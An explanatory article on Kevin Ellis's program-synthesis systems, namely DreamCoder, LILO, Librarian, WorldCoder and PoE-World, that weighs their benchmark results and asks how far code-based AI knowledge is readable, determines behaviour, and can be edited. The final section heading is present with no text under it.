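# Kevin Ellis's program synthesis research and interpretable AI

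## Learning by writing programs, and three tests of transparency

Kevin Ellis is a computer scientist at Cornell University who builds AI systems that learn by writing programs. His systems store much of their knowledge as source code, whereas most AI systems today store it as the weights of a neural network, millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. DreamCoder, the best known of his systems, builds its own collection of reusable functions, and WorldCoder writes a Python program that describes how its surroundings work. People can read and change code, at least in principle, so these systems are a good test of how much transparency a designer can build into an AI from the start.

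Ellis received a doctorate in cognitive science from MIT in 2020, supervised by Joshua Tenenbaum, who builds computer models of human learning, and Armando Solar-Lezama, a specialist in program synthesis. According to a biography for a workshop talk that year, *Growing generalizable, interpretable knowledge with wake-sleep program learning*, Ellis's next steps were a post at the company Common Sense Machines and then Cornell from summer 2021. In the doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for learning to induce programs* (2020), Ellis sought a form of knowledge that is expressive and interpretable, that humans and machines can both reuse, and that generalizes from few examples. Ellis argued that source code can help with all of these. According to the abstract of a Princeton talk from the same year, *Building Machines that Discover Generalizable, Interpretable Knowledge*, such systems "represent knowledge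 as programs, and learn by synthesizing code". Ellis does not expect code to replace neural networks. In a 2025 Harvard talk, *Mental Programs in Humans and Machines*, Ellis reported comparisons in which neither programs nor purely neural representations were better in every case, and described the two as complementary.

### Finding a program that fits the examples

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that does what some examples or a description specify. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, give a tiny task of this kind. The system sees that "Alan Turing" should become "A.T.", and has to find a program that will also turn "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.". Microsoft Excel includes a feature that does this for spreadsheet columns. One solution in Python would be:

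```
def initials(name):
    return ".".join(word[0] for word in name.split()) + "."
```

The function splits the name at the spaces, takes the first letter of each word, puts full stops between the letters and adds one at the end. Many other programs fit the same example. One prints "A.T." whatever the input. Another takes the first and sixth characters, which works for Alan Turing but turns Grace Hopper into "G. .". A second example would rule out both, but a synthesizer often has only a handful of examples, so it needs a way to rank the programs that fit, as well as a way to find them.

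The obvious way to find a program that fits a set of examples is to try every program, shortest first. The search lists all programs of size one, combines them into larger ones, and runs each on the examples until one fits. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) uses a search like this as a baseline, and saves effort by keeping only the shortest of any group of programs that behave identically.

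Even so, blind search soon fails. Ellis and colleagues put its difficulty at roughly breadth^depth, where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of functions worth considering at each choice. With ten functions to choose from at every step, there are 10^5 possible programs with five function calls, and a machine that tests a million programs a second could test them all in a tenth of a second. There are 10^32 programs with 32 calls, which would take the same machine about 3 × 10^18 years. These two lengths come from a list-sorting program that DreamCoder found. The program takes five calls to functions DreamCoder had learned earlier, or 32 calls when written in the functions it started with. Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute force would need more than 10^72 years to find the 32-call version.

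The usual remedy is a domain-specific language, a small programming language whose basic operations suit one kind of task. A language for editing text might offer "split at the spaces" and "take the first letter" but leave out trigonometry. This makes programs shorter and leaves fewer wrong options to try. But somebody has to design a new language for each application, as *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) points out. Other approaches avoid this work. In sketching, the subject of Solar-Lezama's doctoral thesis, a person writes the outline of the program and the machine fills the gaps. Large language models can write directly in a general-purpose language such as Python, and WorldCoder and PoE-World, later systems from Ellis's group, rely on them. DreamCoder extends its own language as it learns.

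### Scoring programs by length

To rank the programs that fit, Ellis and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

P(program | data, library) ∝ P(data | program) × P(program | library)

The library is the set of named, reusable functions from which the system builds its programs. P(data | program) measures how well a program fits the data. For tasks like the initials, it is 1 if the program reproduces the examples and 0 otherwise. For a program that makes random choices, it is the probability that the program would generate the observed data. P(program | library) is the prior, the program's plausibility before the system looks at the data, and it is higher for shorter programs.

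Suppose a library has ten functions, all equally likely at each step. A program with three calls has a prior of 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 1,000. A program with five calls has a prior of one in 100,000. If both reproduce the examples, the shorter program is a hundred times more probable. Taking the negative logarithm turns these probabilities into lengths of about 10 bits and 17 bits, so the most probable program that fits the examples is also the one with the shortest description. In practice, a system can learn that some functions are more common, and those then take fewer bits.

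The score cannot make up for having too few examples. If the only example is Alan Turing, the program that always prints "A.T." fits perfectly and may well be the shortest. But it is also easy to read, so a person who looks at it will see at once that it is wrong.

### When a new function pays for itself

Library learning means adding functions to the library by extracting code that recurs in past solutions. The system uses description length to decide which code is worth extracting. Suppose the same six symbols of code appear in four programs, taking up 24 symbols in total. Moving them into the library under a one-symbol name takes six symbols for the definition and one for each use, or 10 in all, which saves 14. If only one program used the code, the total would rise from six symbols to seven, so extracting it would not help. This count ignores arguments, the inputs that a function needs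 each time a program calls it.

*Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022), which Ellis co-wrote, calculates a function's value the same way. The value is the size of the old programs minus the combined size of the rewritten programs and the function itself. In the paper's running example, three short arithmetic programs all contain the pattern "3 plus something times something", so the algorithm makes that pattern a function with two blanks. Each use replaces three symbols (the plus, the 3 and the times) with one name, which saves six symbols over the three programs. The definition takes five symbols, including the blanks, so on this bare count the function saves only one. The saving is small because every program still has to write out the arguments that fill the blanks.

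The total must include the definition of each library function, because otherwise a system could move every finished program into the library whole and seem to have compressed each one to a single symbol. *babble* (2022), which presents another library-learning algorithm, also counts the library, and in its introductory example a single function for drawing scaled polygons shrinks the whole collection from 208 units of code to 72. The total doesn't account for the effect on search. Every new function adds an option at every step, so a larger library makes programs shorter but each choice harder.

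Shorter programs are often easier to read, but not always. The five-call sorting program is easier to follow than its 32-call equivalent. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (2021) gives a counterexample from drawing. A function for polygons with sides of any length is more natural and more useful than one whose sides always have length 3, yet compression may favour the fixed-length version. In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025), Ellis and co-authors write that merely minimizing program size "has obvious failure modes", since good code should also be natural, elegant and easy to extend. They therefore measure length as negative log probability under a reference distribution, so that unnatural code counts as longer even when it has few symbols.

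People do not seem to choose reusable parts by compressing their past solutions. Hernandez Cano and colleagues had 60 people build geometric patterns on a 10 × 10 grid and let them save any intermediate shape as a helper for later use. Half worked through a sequence in which each pattern extended an earlier one, and the other half got groups of four patterns that shared a hidden component. The helpers people saved were consistent with anticipating future patterns, and algorithms that compress only past solutions could not account for them. The study is only indirect evidence about reading code because it was about building shapes, but it suggests that the functions in a compressed library may not be the ones a person would expect.

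### Programs that predict, and planners that act

Unlike a program that abbreviates names, an agent such as a robot or a game player has to choose one action after another. To do this, it can use a world model, which predicts what happens next given the situation and an action. A planner is the procedure that uses the world model to choose actions. In a simple maze, the world model might predict that "move right" shifts the agent one square unless there is a wall. The planner tries out sequences of moves inside the model and picks one that ends at the exit.

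Many world models are neural networks, and *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) notes that these need vast amounts of training data. A code world model is an ordinary program, and the rule about walls is a line in it that a person can find and check. That line does not explain everything the agent does, because the agent will behave differently if the same program is used with a different goal or with a planner that looks only two moves ahead.

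### Readable from the start, or explained afterwards

Researchers can design an AI system to be understandable from the start, or they can train it first and try to explain it later. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) calls these the intrinsic and post-hoc paradigms. Program synthesis is an intrinsic approach. In a typical post-hoc method, researchers train a small decision tree to imitate a neural network and then read the tree.

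The tree only approximates the network, so it may give a reason that played no part in the network's decision. Cynthia Rudin made this argument in 2019, and *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) repeats it to support using inherently interpretable models wherever the stakes are high. In *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Du, Liu and Hu (2018) describe a trade-off in which a model that is interpretable by design gives undistorted explanations but may predict less accurately, while a post-hoc method keeps the original model's accuracy. The loss of accuracy depends on the task. The insurance paper cites a comparison in which interpretable models predicted whether offenders would reoffend as well as opaque ones did. That result is weak evidence about how interpretable models would do at holding a conversation or writing software, where the strongest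 systems are all large neural networks.

For those networks, after-the-fact explanation is the main option, and two prominent teams have adopted less ambitious goals for it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's group moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering of trained networks during 2025. Anthropic's team long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms inside its models. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because developers already need help to catch and investigate misbehaviour. These changes do not show that the intrinsic approach works any better.

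### Three tests

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) quotes Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, who call inherent interpretability, or interpretability by design, "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted". Three questions can be used to check this claim for systems that learn programs.

One test is whether a person can read the program. A fair check is whether someone who has read it can predict its output for a new input. For example, a reader of the `initials` function can work out that "Jean-Paul Sartre" will give "J.S.", because the function splits only at spaces. A program doesn't pass just because it is written in code. Ellis and colleagues themselves describe the 32-call sorting program as "long and cryptic".

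One test of transparency is whether the program determines the behaviour. The `initials` function does so completely, but in other systems the readable part covers only some of what happens. Neural module networks, for example, answer a question about a text by assembling a chain of steps such as "find, filter, take the largest number". The chain is easy to follow, but how the network arrives at it may not be. With an agent, one also has to check how far the behaviour depends on the planner, the goal and any neural network that feeds the program its inputs. A system counts as transparent here only if a person can read the learned program and the program determines the behaviour in question.

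A program is editable if a person can change it and get the intended result. Even clear code can fail this test. Someone who wants "AT" instead of "A.T." might delete the full stop that joins the letters and get "AT.", because the last full stop comes from a different part of the line. If four programs call one library function, an edit to that function changes all four, which helps if all four were wrong in the same way and does harm if one of them was right. In several recent systems, a language model rewrites the code when a prediction fails, but its success is not evidence that a person could have found the right line to change.

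## Libraries of learned functions: DreamCoder and LILO

DreamCoder starts with a small programming language and usually 100 to 200 practice tasks. As it works through the tasks, it builds a library of new functions and trains a neural network to choose among them. A person can read the library but not the network, so DreamCoder's transparency depends on what each does.

The practice tasks have to be related. In the 2021 conference version of the DreamCoder paper, Ellis and colleagues explain that mixing easy list problems with hard graph problems would not work, because functions learned on the lists would not help with the graphs.

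### The learning cycle

DreamCoder cycles through wake, abstraction and dreaming phases. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve the practice tasks. Its recognition network takes a task's examples as input and estimates which functions the solution will need, and DreamCoder tries the most likely programs first. It runs each candidate on the examples and keeps up to five solutions per task, favouring those with a short description length.

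In the abstraction phase, DreamCoder looks for code that its solutions share. This is harder than finding repeated text. Suppose it has solved two tasks, doubling every number in a list and subtracting one from every number. DreamCoder writes in lambda calculus, a compact mathematical notation for functions, but in Python the solutions would look roughly like this:

```
def double_all(numbers):
    if not numbers:
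        return []
    return [numbers[0] + numbers[0]] + double_all(numbers[1:])

def subtract_from_all(numbers):
    if not numbers:
        return []
    return [numbers[0] - 1] + subtract_from_all(numbers[1:])
```

Both functions go through the list and apply an operation to each number. The operation differs and sits in the middle of the code they share, so the shared code isn't one continuous block. DreamCoder therefore considers other ways of writing the same programs, about 10^14 in this example. It can represent them all within minutes because it stores the pieces they have in common only once. One rewriting separates "do this to every element" from "double it" or "subtract one". The shared part is `map`, a standard function in many programming languages. DreamCoder adds the function that most improves its overall score, which rewards a small library and short programs, and repeats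 this until no addition improves the score.

In the dreaming phase, DreamCoder trains the recognition network. There are too few practice tasks for this, so DreamCoder makes more by assembling random programs from the library and running them. It then solves these new tasks and trains the network to predict the solutions. Half the training data comes from the invented tasks and half from practice tasks it has already solved.

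The main drawback of a growing library is that it adds options at every step of the search. The trained network offsets this by steering the search away from unlikely options.

### Sorting, text editing and physics

An experiment with lists shows how the functions build on one another. DreamCoder had 109 practice tasks, each with 15 examples, and added about 20 functions to its library. One of them keeps only the elements of a list that meet a condition. DreamCoder used it to write a function that finds the largest number, and used that function to write one that finds the nth largest. It could then sort a list by finding the nth largest number for each n in turn. This sorting program is the five-call program from the previous section, which would take 32 calls in the starting language. DreamCoder found it after six cycles, with less than ten minutes of search.

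Ellis and colleagues also tested DreamCoder on 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 program synthesis competition. Before learning, it solved 3.7% of them within ten minutes each. After practising on 128 other tasks, it solved 79.6%, and its average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. The best synthesizer in the competition had solved 82.4%, with an hour and eight processors for each problem. With the same time and processors, DreamCoder solved 84.3%. The competition supplied a hand-made set of functions for each problem, whereas DreamCoder used one library it had learned.

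To test DreamCoder on physics, Ellis and colleagues gave it numerical examples of 60 laws and mathematical identities from revision sheets for two American exams. It began with arithmetic and a few general functions for handling lists, but none specifically for vectors. After eight cycles it had found programs for 93% of the equations. It had also learned to add vectors and compute their lengths and inner products, and had built a general inverse-square function that it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. The examples were computed from the equations themselves, which made the task much easier than discovering a law from messy measurements.

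Learning takes a lot of computation for such small problems. Training on one domain typically took about a day on 20 to 100 processors. In the most demanding experiment, DreamCoder started from a handful of operations from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp. It solved all 20 of the introductory programming exercises it was given and rebuilt many standard list functions, but this took around five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of processor time.

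### What people can read in DreamCoder

Ellis and colleagues write that programs are "richly human-interpretable" by design, and that DreamCoder's layers of learned code are "naturally interpretable and explainable by humans". Their evidence in the main text is their own inspection of the libraries. After DreamCoder had practiced drawing for 20 cycles, they found functions for polygons, circles and spirals in its library. After it had practiced building towers of blocks, they found functions for arches, staircases and bridges. In the main text, they report no test in which other people read a function and predicted its output, or edited one.

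The inspection is some evidence that the learned functions are interpretable. Many of them match ideas that programmers and physicists already use, such as filtering a list or taking an inner product, and a specialist can check the match. But the people who inspected the functions had built the system and knew the tasks. They also supplied names such as "maximum" and "arch", since DreamCoder does not name the functions it creates. A newcomer would see unnamed functions written in lambda calculus and would have to work out what each one was for.

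DreamCoder does better on the other half of transparency, whether the program determines the behaviour. Once DreamCoder has found a program that sorts lists, that program runs without the recognition network. The network affects which programs DreamCoder finds before the search runs out of time. It also shapes the library indirectly, since DreamCoder can extract functions only from tasks it has solved. Ellis and colleagues found that versions with the network ended up with deeper libraries, in which more functions build on other functions.

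A reader of the library therefore can't tell which new tasks DreamCoder will solve. Ellis and colleagues call the network's contribution implicit, procedural knowledge, as opposed to the explicit knowledge in the library. In *Bayesian Program Learning by Decompiling Amortized Knowledge*, Palmarini, Lucas and Siddharth (2023) try to put some of the network's knowledge into readable form by using the trained network to choose which pieces of code should become library functions.

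### LILO adds names and descriptions

*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) presents a successor to DreamCoder that uses language models to find programs and document the library. Ellis is not an author, but the acknowledgements credit Ellis for ideas, infrastructure, feedback and guidance. Ellis also co-wrote *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, which introduced Stitch, the tool LILO uses to extract shared functions. Stitch is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method, so LILO can rebuild its whole library in every cycle and drop functions that are no longer useful.

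Grand and colleagues criticize DreamCoder's libraries as "not necessarily interpretable", because a reader needs to know both the domain and lambda calculus to decipher them. Stitch has the same problem, since it gives its functions labels such as `fn_42` that don't describe what the functions do.

LILO addresses this by having a language model write a name and a description for each function. In the string-editing tasks, for example, many solutions contained the expression "a or e or i or o or u", which Stitch extracted as `fn_42`. LILO then gave a language model the expression and some solved tasks that used it, such as replacing every vowel with an "s", and the model named it `vowel_regex` (a regex is a pattern for matching text). Later functions could use this name. A consonant became `not vowel_regex`, and a function that replaces consonants became `replace_consonant_with_substring`.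 DreamCoder would have had difficulty finding the vowel expression because there are 26^5, almost 12 million, ways to fill its five places with letters, whereas the language model had already learned which letters are vowels.

Grand and colleagues tested LILO on string editing, answering questions about simple scenes, and drawing. The table gives the average percentage of test tasks solved over three runs.

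| System | String editing | Scene reasoning | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder variant | 43.93 | 94.50 | 28.53 |
| Language model, no library | 76.13 | 88.67 | 32.13 |
| Language model with unnamed functions | 53.20 | 85.76 | 21.02 |
| Language model with documented functions | 62.93 | 88.03 | 21.02 |
| Language model and step-by-step search, no library | 76.60 | 96.44 | 37.84 |
| Full LILO | 77.07 | 96.76 | 48.95 |

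Giving the language model a library of unnamed functions made it worse. Grand and colleagues report drops of 30.60 percentage points in string editing, 2.91 in scene reasoning and 11.11 in drawing. The string-editing figure compares the best runs, and the averages differ by 22.93 points. Adding names and descriptions to the functions recovered 9.73 points in string editing, 2.27 in scene reasoning and nothing in drawing. On average, the language model still did no better with a documented library than with no library.

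Full LILO also runs a DreamCoder-style search through possible programs. It beat the DreamCoder variant by 33.14 points in string editing, 2.26 in scene reasoning and 20.42 in drawing. That variant was stronger than the original DreamCoder in some ways, since it used the tasks' written descriptions and Stitch. Much of LILO's lead in string editing came from the language model, which scored 76.13% there without any library. Comparing LILO with a system that has a language model and search but no library is a fairer measure of what the library adds. LILO beat that system by under half a point in string editing and scene reasoning, and by 11 points in drawing, where results varied widely from run to run.

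Another experiment gives better evidence that the functions themselves are useful. Grand and colleagues froze each finished library and ran an ordinary search with it, without a language model. This search doesn't use the functions' names, so any gain must come from their code. With only the starting functions, it solved 22% of the string-editing tasks and 0.9% of the drawing tasks. With LILO's library, it solved 64.27% and 41.14%.

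These experiments show how well a language model or a search procedure can use a library. None of them measures whether people understand the library, and a name that helps a language model may not help a person.

### When the description is wrong

Grand and colleagues also found mistakes in the documentation. One of LILO's functions draws polygons with sides of equal length, but its description refers to the length doubling. The language model documents functions one after another and sees its earlier descriptions, so it can reuse a phrase that suits one function in the description of another, where it is false. The model also named two of the polygon functions after moving and rotating in a loop, which describes how the code works but not what it draws.

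These descriptions are after-the-fact explanations of code, written by a neural network. They can be wrong in the same way as a decision tree that imitates a neural network. LILO's advantage is that people can check the code, and anyone who runs the polygon function will see that its sides don't grow. But people who can't follow the code need the description most and are the least likely to notice a mistake. Someone who relied on the description to edit the function might try to remove a doubling step that isn't there.

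### Which libraries do people prefer?

*Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, from Ellis's group, introduces Librarian, a method for refactoring code, which means reorganizing it without changing what it does. Librarian groups similar Python programs and has a language model propose several ways to rewrite each group around a shared library. It rejects any version that fails a test the original programs passed, then keeps the one with the shortest description length, calculated using probabilities from a language model.

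To test whether this score matches human taste, the researchers compared it with the number of tokens (the chunks of text that language models process) and the Maintainability Index, a traditional software-engineering score. They used each score to choose rewritten versions of the same competition programs. Fourteen participants made 129 judgments, each time viewing the original programs next to two rewritten versions and saying which they preferred.

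The study's participants tended to prefer the versions with the shortest description length, followed by those with the fewest tokens and then those that did best on the Maintainability Index. Only the difference between description length and the Maintainability Index was statistically significant. The study therefore does not show that description length matches developers' preferences better than token count does, although the paper's abstract concludes that description length "best aligns with developer preferences".

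An earlier version of *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* reported a smaller study with 19 problems and four judges, all authors of the paper, who did not know how the versions had scored. The judges were told to give most weight to whether a function could be useful in other programs. They were also told to consider readability, but to ignore comments in the code. Under those instructions, LILO's written descriptions would have counted for little.

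Both studies measured preference rather than comprehension. A person can prefer a tidy library without knowing what its functions return, and neither study asked people to predict an output or make an edit. The newer benchmark *CodeTaste* also tests preference, by comparing the refactorings that coding agents choose with those that human developers chose in real projects.

### Do systems use the functions they learn?

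Readers can learn little about a system's behaviour from a readable library if the system never calls its functions, and editing an unused function would change nothing. DreamCoder's sorting program calls the learned function for the nth largest number, which in turn relies on simpler learned functions. Scoring libraries by description length also encourages such reuse.

Systems that let a language model write and store its own functions have no such guarantee. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined two of them: TroVE, which builds a toolbox of functions for solving problems with code, and LEGO-Prover, which collects lemmas, or intermediate results, for mathematical proofs. Neither directly reused the tools it had learned. Both outperformed their baselines, but further experiments suggested that indirect reuse, such as basing a new function on an old one, could not fully explain the gains.

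In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) examined LEGO-Prover in more depth and were again sceptical. They argue that researchers should observe how a system uses its library and give the baseline the same computing budget. Otherwise a system may seem to benefit from its library when it has only had more attempts. Neither study tested DreamCoder or LILO, and both examined systems built on language models that are now several generations old.

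Librarian falls in between. On ten sets of competition programs, it produced libraries of about ten functions, and programs called each function about five times on average. A library learned from five model files in Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used collection of AI models, cut the description length of a second group of files to 73% of the original. But 38% of the functions in the competition libraries were used only once. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* defends these as "a feature, not a bug", because a separate function can make a program's structure clearer even if nothing else calls it. A single-use function is also safer to edit, since the change affects only one program.

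## World models written as code: WorldCoder and PoE-World

WorldCoder and PoE-World use a language model to write a world model as code and leave the planning to conventional search. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on both the world model and the planner, whereas a DreamCoder program that sorts a list completely determines its output.

### How WorldCoder learns

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an agent that receives the state of its world as a list of objects. A door, for example, has a position and fields for whether it is open and whether it is locked. The agent's world model is a Python program with two main functions. The transition function takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Given the current goal, the reward function returns the reward for that step and whether the goal has been reached.

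The agent begins without a world model, so it acts at random and records what each action did. After at least ten actions, GPT-4 receives seven of these records and a template, and writes a first version of the code. WorldCoder then runs the code on every record. If a prediction is wrong, GPT-4 tries to repair the program using the record that it got wrong. A procedure called REx decides which version to repair next, favouring versions that explain more of the records and versions it has seldom picked. Once a version predicts every record correctly, the planner uses it to choose actions, though the agent still takes one action in 20 at random. If a new record contradicts the program, the repairs start again.

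One of the test worlds was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In condensed form, the rule that WorldCoder learned for a move is:

```
if wall(ahead):
    stay()
elif box(ahead) and (wall(beyond) or box(beyond)):
    stay()                # the box is stuck
elif box(ahead):
    push_box_and_step()
else:
    step()
```

Someone who has never played Sokoban could read this and predict what happens when two boxes stand in a row.

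### The optimism constraint

Early on, many programs fit the records, and some are useless for planning. If the agent has never earned a reward, a reward function that always returns zero fits perfectly. WorldCoder therefore requires two things of a program:

- **Fit:** for every recorded step, the program returns the next state and reward that the agent observed.
- **Optimism:** starting from the beginning of the episode, at least one sequence of actions reaches the goal and earns a positive reward, according to the program.

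The optimism constraint makes GPT-4 guess. If the goal is to open a door with a key and the agent has never touched the key, GPT-4 might write a reward for touching it. The guess may be wrong, but it leads the agent to the key, which it needs to open the door.

Tang and colleagues trace this process in a task where the agent has to pick up a box behind a locked door. In an early program, the agent could walk through the door. The agent tried this and failed, so GPT-4 corrected the code. In the next program, the agent could pick up the key by stepping onto it, which also failed when the agent tried it. Later versions included the correct rules for opening the door and, finally, the rule that the agent has to drop the key before it can pick up the box. The agent learned all this in no more than 100 actions. PPO, a standard algorithm that trains a neural network by trial and error, had not solved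 the task after 300 million actions.

A theorem in the paper explains the efficiency. Each plan either reaches the goal or exposes a mistake in the program, so the agent needs at most

D × (K + 1)

actions. D is the number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart, and K is the largest number of independent observations that it could take to pin down the right program. If D were 20 and K were 5, the limit would be 120 actions. The theorem assumes a deterministic world, a perfect planner and a synthesizer that always finds a program meeting both constraints. It also leaves out the cost of finding those programs.

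Optimism makes the code harder to audit because a finished program doesn't show which lines are based on observations and which ones GPT-4 added to make the goal reachable. A reader would have to check the records to tell them apart.

### WorldCoder's results

WorldCoder built its Sokoban model from the agent's first 50 actions, and the program also worked on levels with more boxes. Neural networks trained by trial and error needed over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. That comparison favours WorldCoder, because GPT-4 almost certainly knew Sokoban from its training data. But this knowledge was not enough to play well, since ReAct, a method in which a language model reasons about each move before making it, solved only 15% of basic levels. Tang and colleagues also added teleporters, which ordinary Sokoban does not have, and WorldCoder learned that they stop working when a box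 blocks them.

Learning Sokoban took about 400,000 tokens, at a cost of around $15. After that the agent could play without calling the language model, whereas ReAct needs a call for every move. The agent still failed on very hard levels, such as those with five or more boxes. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the planner, which could not search far enough ahead. Checking the world model for mistakes would not have predicted those failures.

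The largest programs, at more than 250 lines, came from AlfWorld, a simulated household with tasks such as putting a hot egg in the fridge. The agent typically solved a task in its first episode, after about 20 exploratory steps. Without the optimism constraint, it earned no reward on any task. In AlfWorld, the planner also favoured plans whose descriptions shared words with the goal, so for "put a hot alarmclock in desk" it first explored plans that mentioned alarm clocks and desks. This preference affects the agent's behaviour but is not part of the learned program.

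### Who edits the code?

According to its abstract, WorldCoder can "transfer its knowledge across environments by editing its code". In the experiments, GPT-4 does the editing. The clearest test uses five tasks from Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds. When the agent moves from an empty room to one with a key and a locked door, GPT-4 extends the old program to cover the new objects, which takes fewer episodes than starting again. The third task has a new goal, opening a door, but no new rules. GPT-4 wrote a reward function for it that worked without further practice. The agent struggled when GPT-4 wrote a new reward function without the optimism constraint, because nothing caught GPT-4's mistakes.

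Tang and colleagues also argue that code lets people audit what the system knows, since programming languages "are designed to be human-interpretable". But none of their experiments had a person find a fault in a world model, change it and check the agent's behaviour.

The AlfWorld program in the appendix suggests that such a test would not be trivial. The program has a function that heats food in a microwave, but the transition function never calls it, so someone who improved it would see no change in behaviour. The transition function instead calls `move_and_heat`, which contains only a comment and an instruction to do nothing. The program also has two sets of functions for cooling and uses only one. An experienced programmer could sort this out, and ordinary software tools can flag unused code, but the program is still awkward to edit because GPT-4 was required only to make it fit the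 records.

### PoE-World combines many short programs

WorldCoder has to find one program that explains everything, and that program can't express uncertainty. Piriyakulkij and colleagues designed PoE-World for video games, where objects interact in many ways and some events are random. Its world model consists of programmatic experts, short programs that each predict one aspect of the next state. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, one expert sets the player's horizontal velocity to −1 when the player is on a conveyor belt and no button is pressed. Another makes the player jump when the player is on a platform and FIRE is pressed.

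PoE-World converts each expert's output into probabilities. Most of the probability goes to the value that the code sets, and a little goes to every alternative. An expert whose condition does not hold gives all values the same probability, so it has no effect. PoE-World then multiplies the experts' probabilities, after raising each to a learned weight:

P(next state) ∝ P₁^w₁ × P₂^w₂ × P₃^w₃ × …

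Suppose a player's velocity can be −2 or +2. Expert A gives these values probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and has a weight of 1. Expert B gives them 0.3 and 0.7 and has a weight of 0.5.

- For −2, the product is 0.8 × 0.3^0.5, or about 0.438.
- For +2, it is 0.2 × 0.7^0.5, or about 0.167.

Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 0.72 and 0.28. If expert B's weight were 2, the probabilities would be 0.42 and 0.58, and +2 would become the more likely velocity, even though the text of both programs would be the same. A reader therefore needs the weights as well as the code to know what PoE-World predicts.

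The weights also complicate editing. If two experts with a weight of 1 each give "up" a probability of 0.9 and "down" 0.1, their combined probability for "up" is 0.99. If a person reverses one expert's probabilities, the result is an even split, because the other expert still favors "up". To get the intended change, the person would have to find every expert that applies to the situation or refit the weights.

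To learn a game, PoE-World starts with a recording of fewer than 1,000 frames, or under a minute of play. GPT-4o suggests reasons for the changes in the recording, such as "touching a ladder sets the player's vertical velocity to −4", and turns each reason into a program, called an expert. An optimizer then chooses the expert weights that make the recording most probable, and PoE-World deletes experts with weights below 0.01. Once the agent starts playing, PoE-World repeats these steps with the new frames.

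### Pong and Montezuma's Revenge

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game in which the player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull to reach a key. They also made a version of Pong with three balls and three opponents, and a version of Montezuma's Revenge with a new layout that has more skulls and ladders. PoE-World got no recordings of these altered versions.

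In Pong, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so −21 is the worst result. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent scores only if it collects the key.

| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma | Altered Montezuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −20.67 | −20.00 | 0 | 0 |
| ReAct | −20.00 | −20.67 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.00 | −18.66 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with PoE-World's planner | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
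| PoE-World | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World did best among the agents trained for at most 3,000 steps, but it lost at Pong by a wide margin, while PPO won easily with enough training. The scores of 100 in Montezuma's Revenge overstate PoE-World's reliability, because the researchers ran the planner three times on each world model. Across all runs, PoE-World reached the key in 5 of 9 attempts in the original game and 4 of 9 in the altered one.

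The planner succeeded more often when it could rule out impossible scenes. PoE-World learns constraints for this purpose, for example that the player's feet must be level with the top of a conveyor belt. Without these constraints, the planner succeeded in 2 of 9 tries in each version, although prediction accuracy hardly changed. Anyone assessing the agent from its experts alone would miss the constraints' effect on planning.

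The world model can also be used as a simulator to train a neural network. After pretraining in PoE-World's simulation, a network trained with PPO needed 200,000 steps in the real game to beat random play, compared with a million without pretraining. But the network then chooses the actions, so the readable program no longer determines the agent's behaviour.

### Longer programs and better predictions

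On 1,000 random frames of Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World predicted the whole next observation correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. For individual properties of moving objects, the figures were 76% and 58%. PoE-World's program had over 4,000 lines, while WorldCoder's had fewer than 100. The extra code captured more of the game, including how platforms and ladders limit the player's movement. PoE-World still got most frames at least partly wrong, so understanding all 4,000 lines would not give a person a fully accurate model of the game.

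WorldCoder's short program mistakenly let the player fire bullets, which is impossible in Montezuma's Revenge. The name of the FIRE button may have misled the language model. Someone who knows the game could find and delete the faulty lines, which is an advantage over a neural network, where the same mistake would be spread across many weights. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest that WorldCoder keeps such errors because it has no way to reduce the influence of one faulty part. PoE-World can give a bad expert a low weight or remove it.

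WorldCoder's program also let the player fly around the map because it lacked the rules that would prevent this. That mistake is harder to find by reading the code, since a reader has to know which rules should be there.

Each expert in PoE-World is short enough to check in about a minute, but there are hundreds of them. A reader can easily learn what one expert predicts about conveyor belts. But to work out what happens when the player jumps from a belt towards a ladder, the reader would have to find all the relevant experts and combine their weights, and it would be easier to run the program.

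Piriyakulkij and colleagues acknowledge that PoE-World does not model how the game looks and relies on OCAtari, a tool that reads object positions from the game's memory. They tested only two games, partly because they had to fix OCAtari by hand for each. They also note that code is not inherently modular, since programs can be monolithic and neural networks can have separate parts. They consider finding a single program for the whole world model "intractable not just for the real world, but even for Atari".

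### Code world models in 2026

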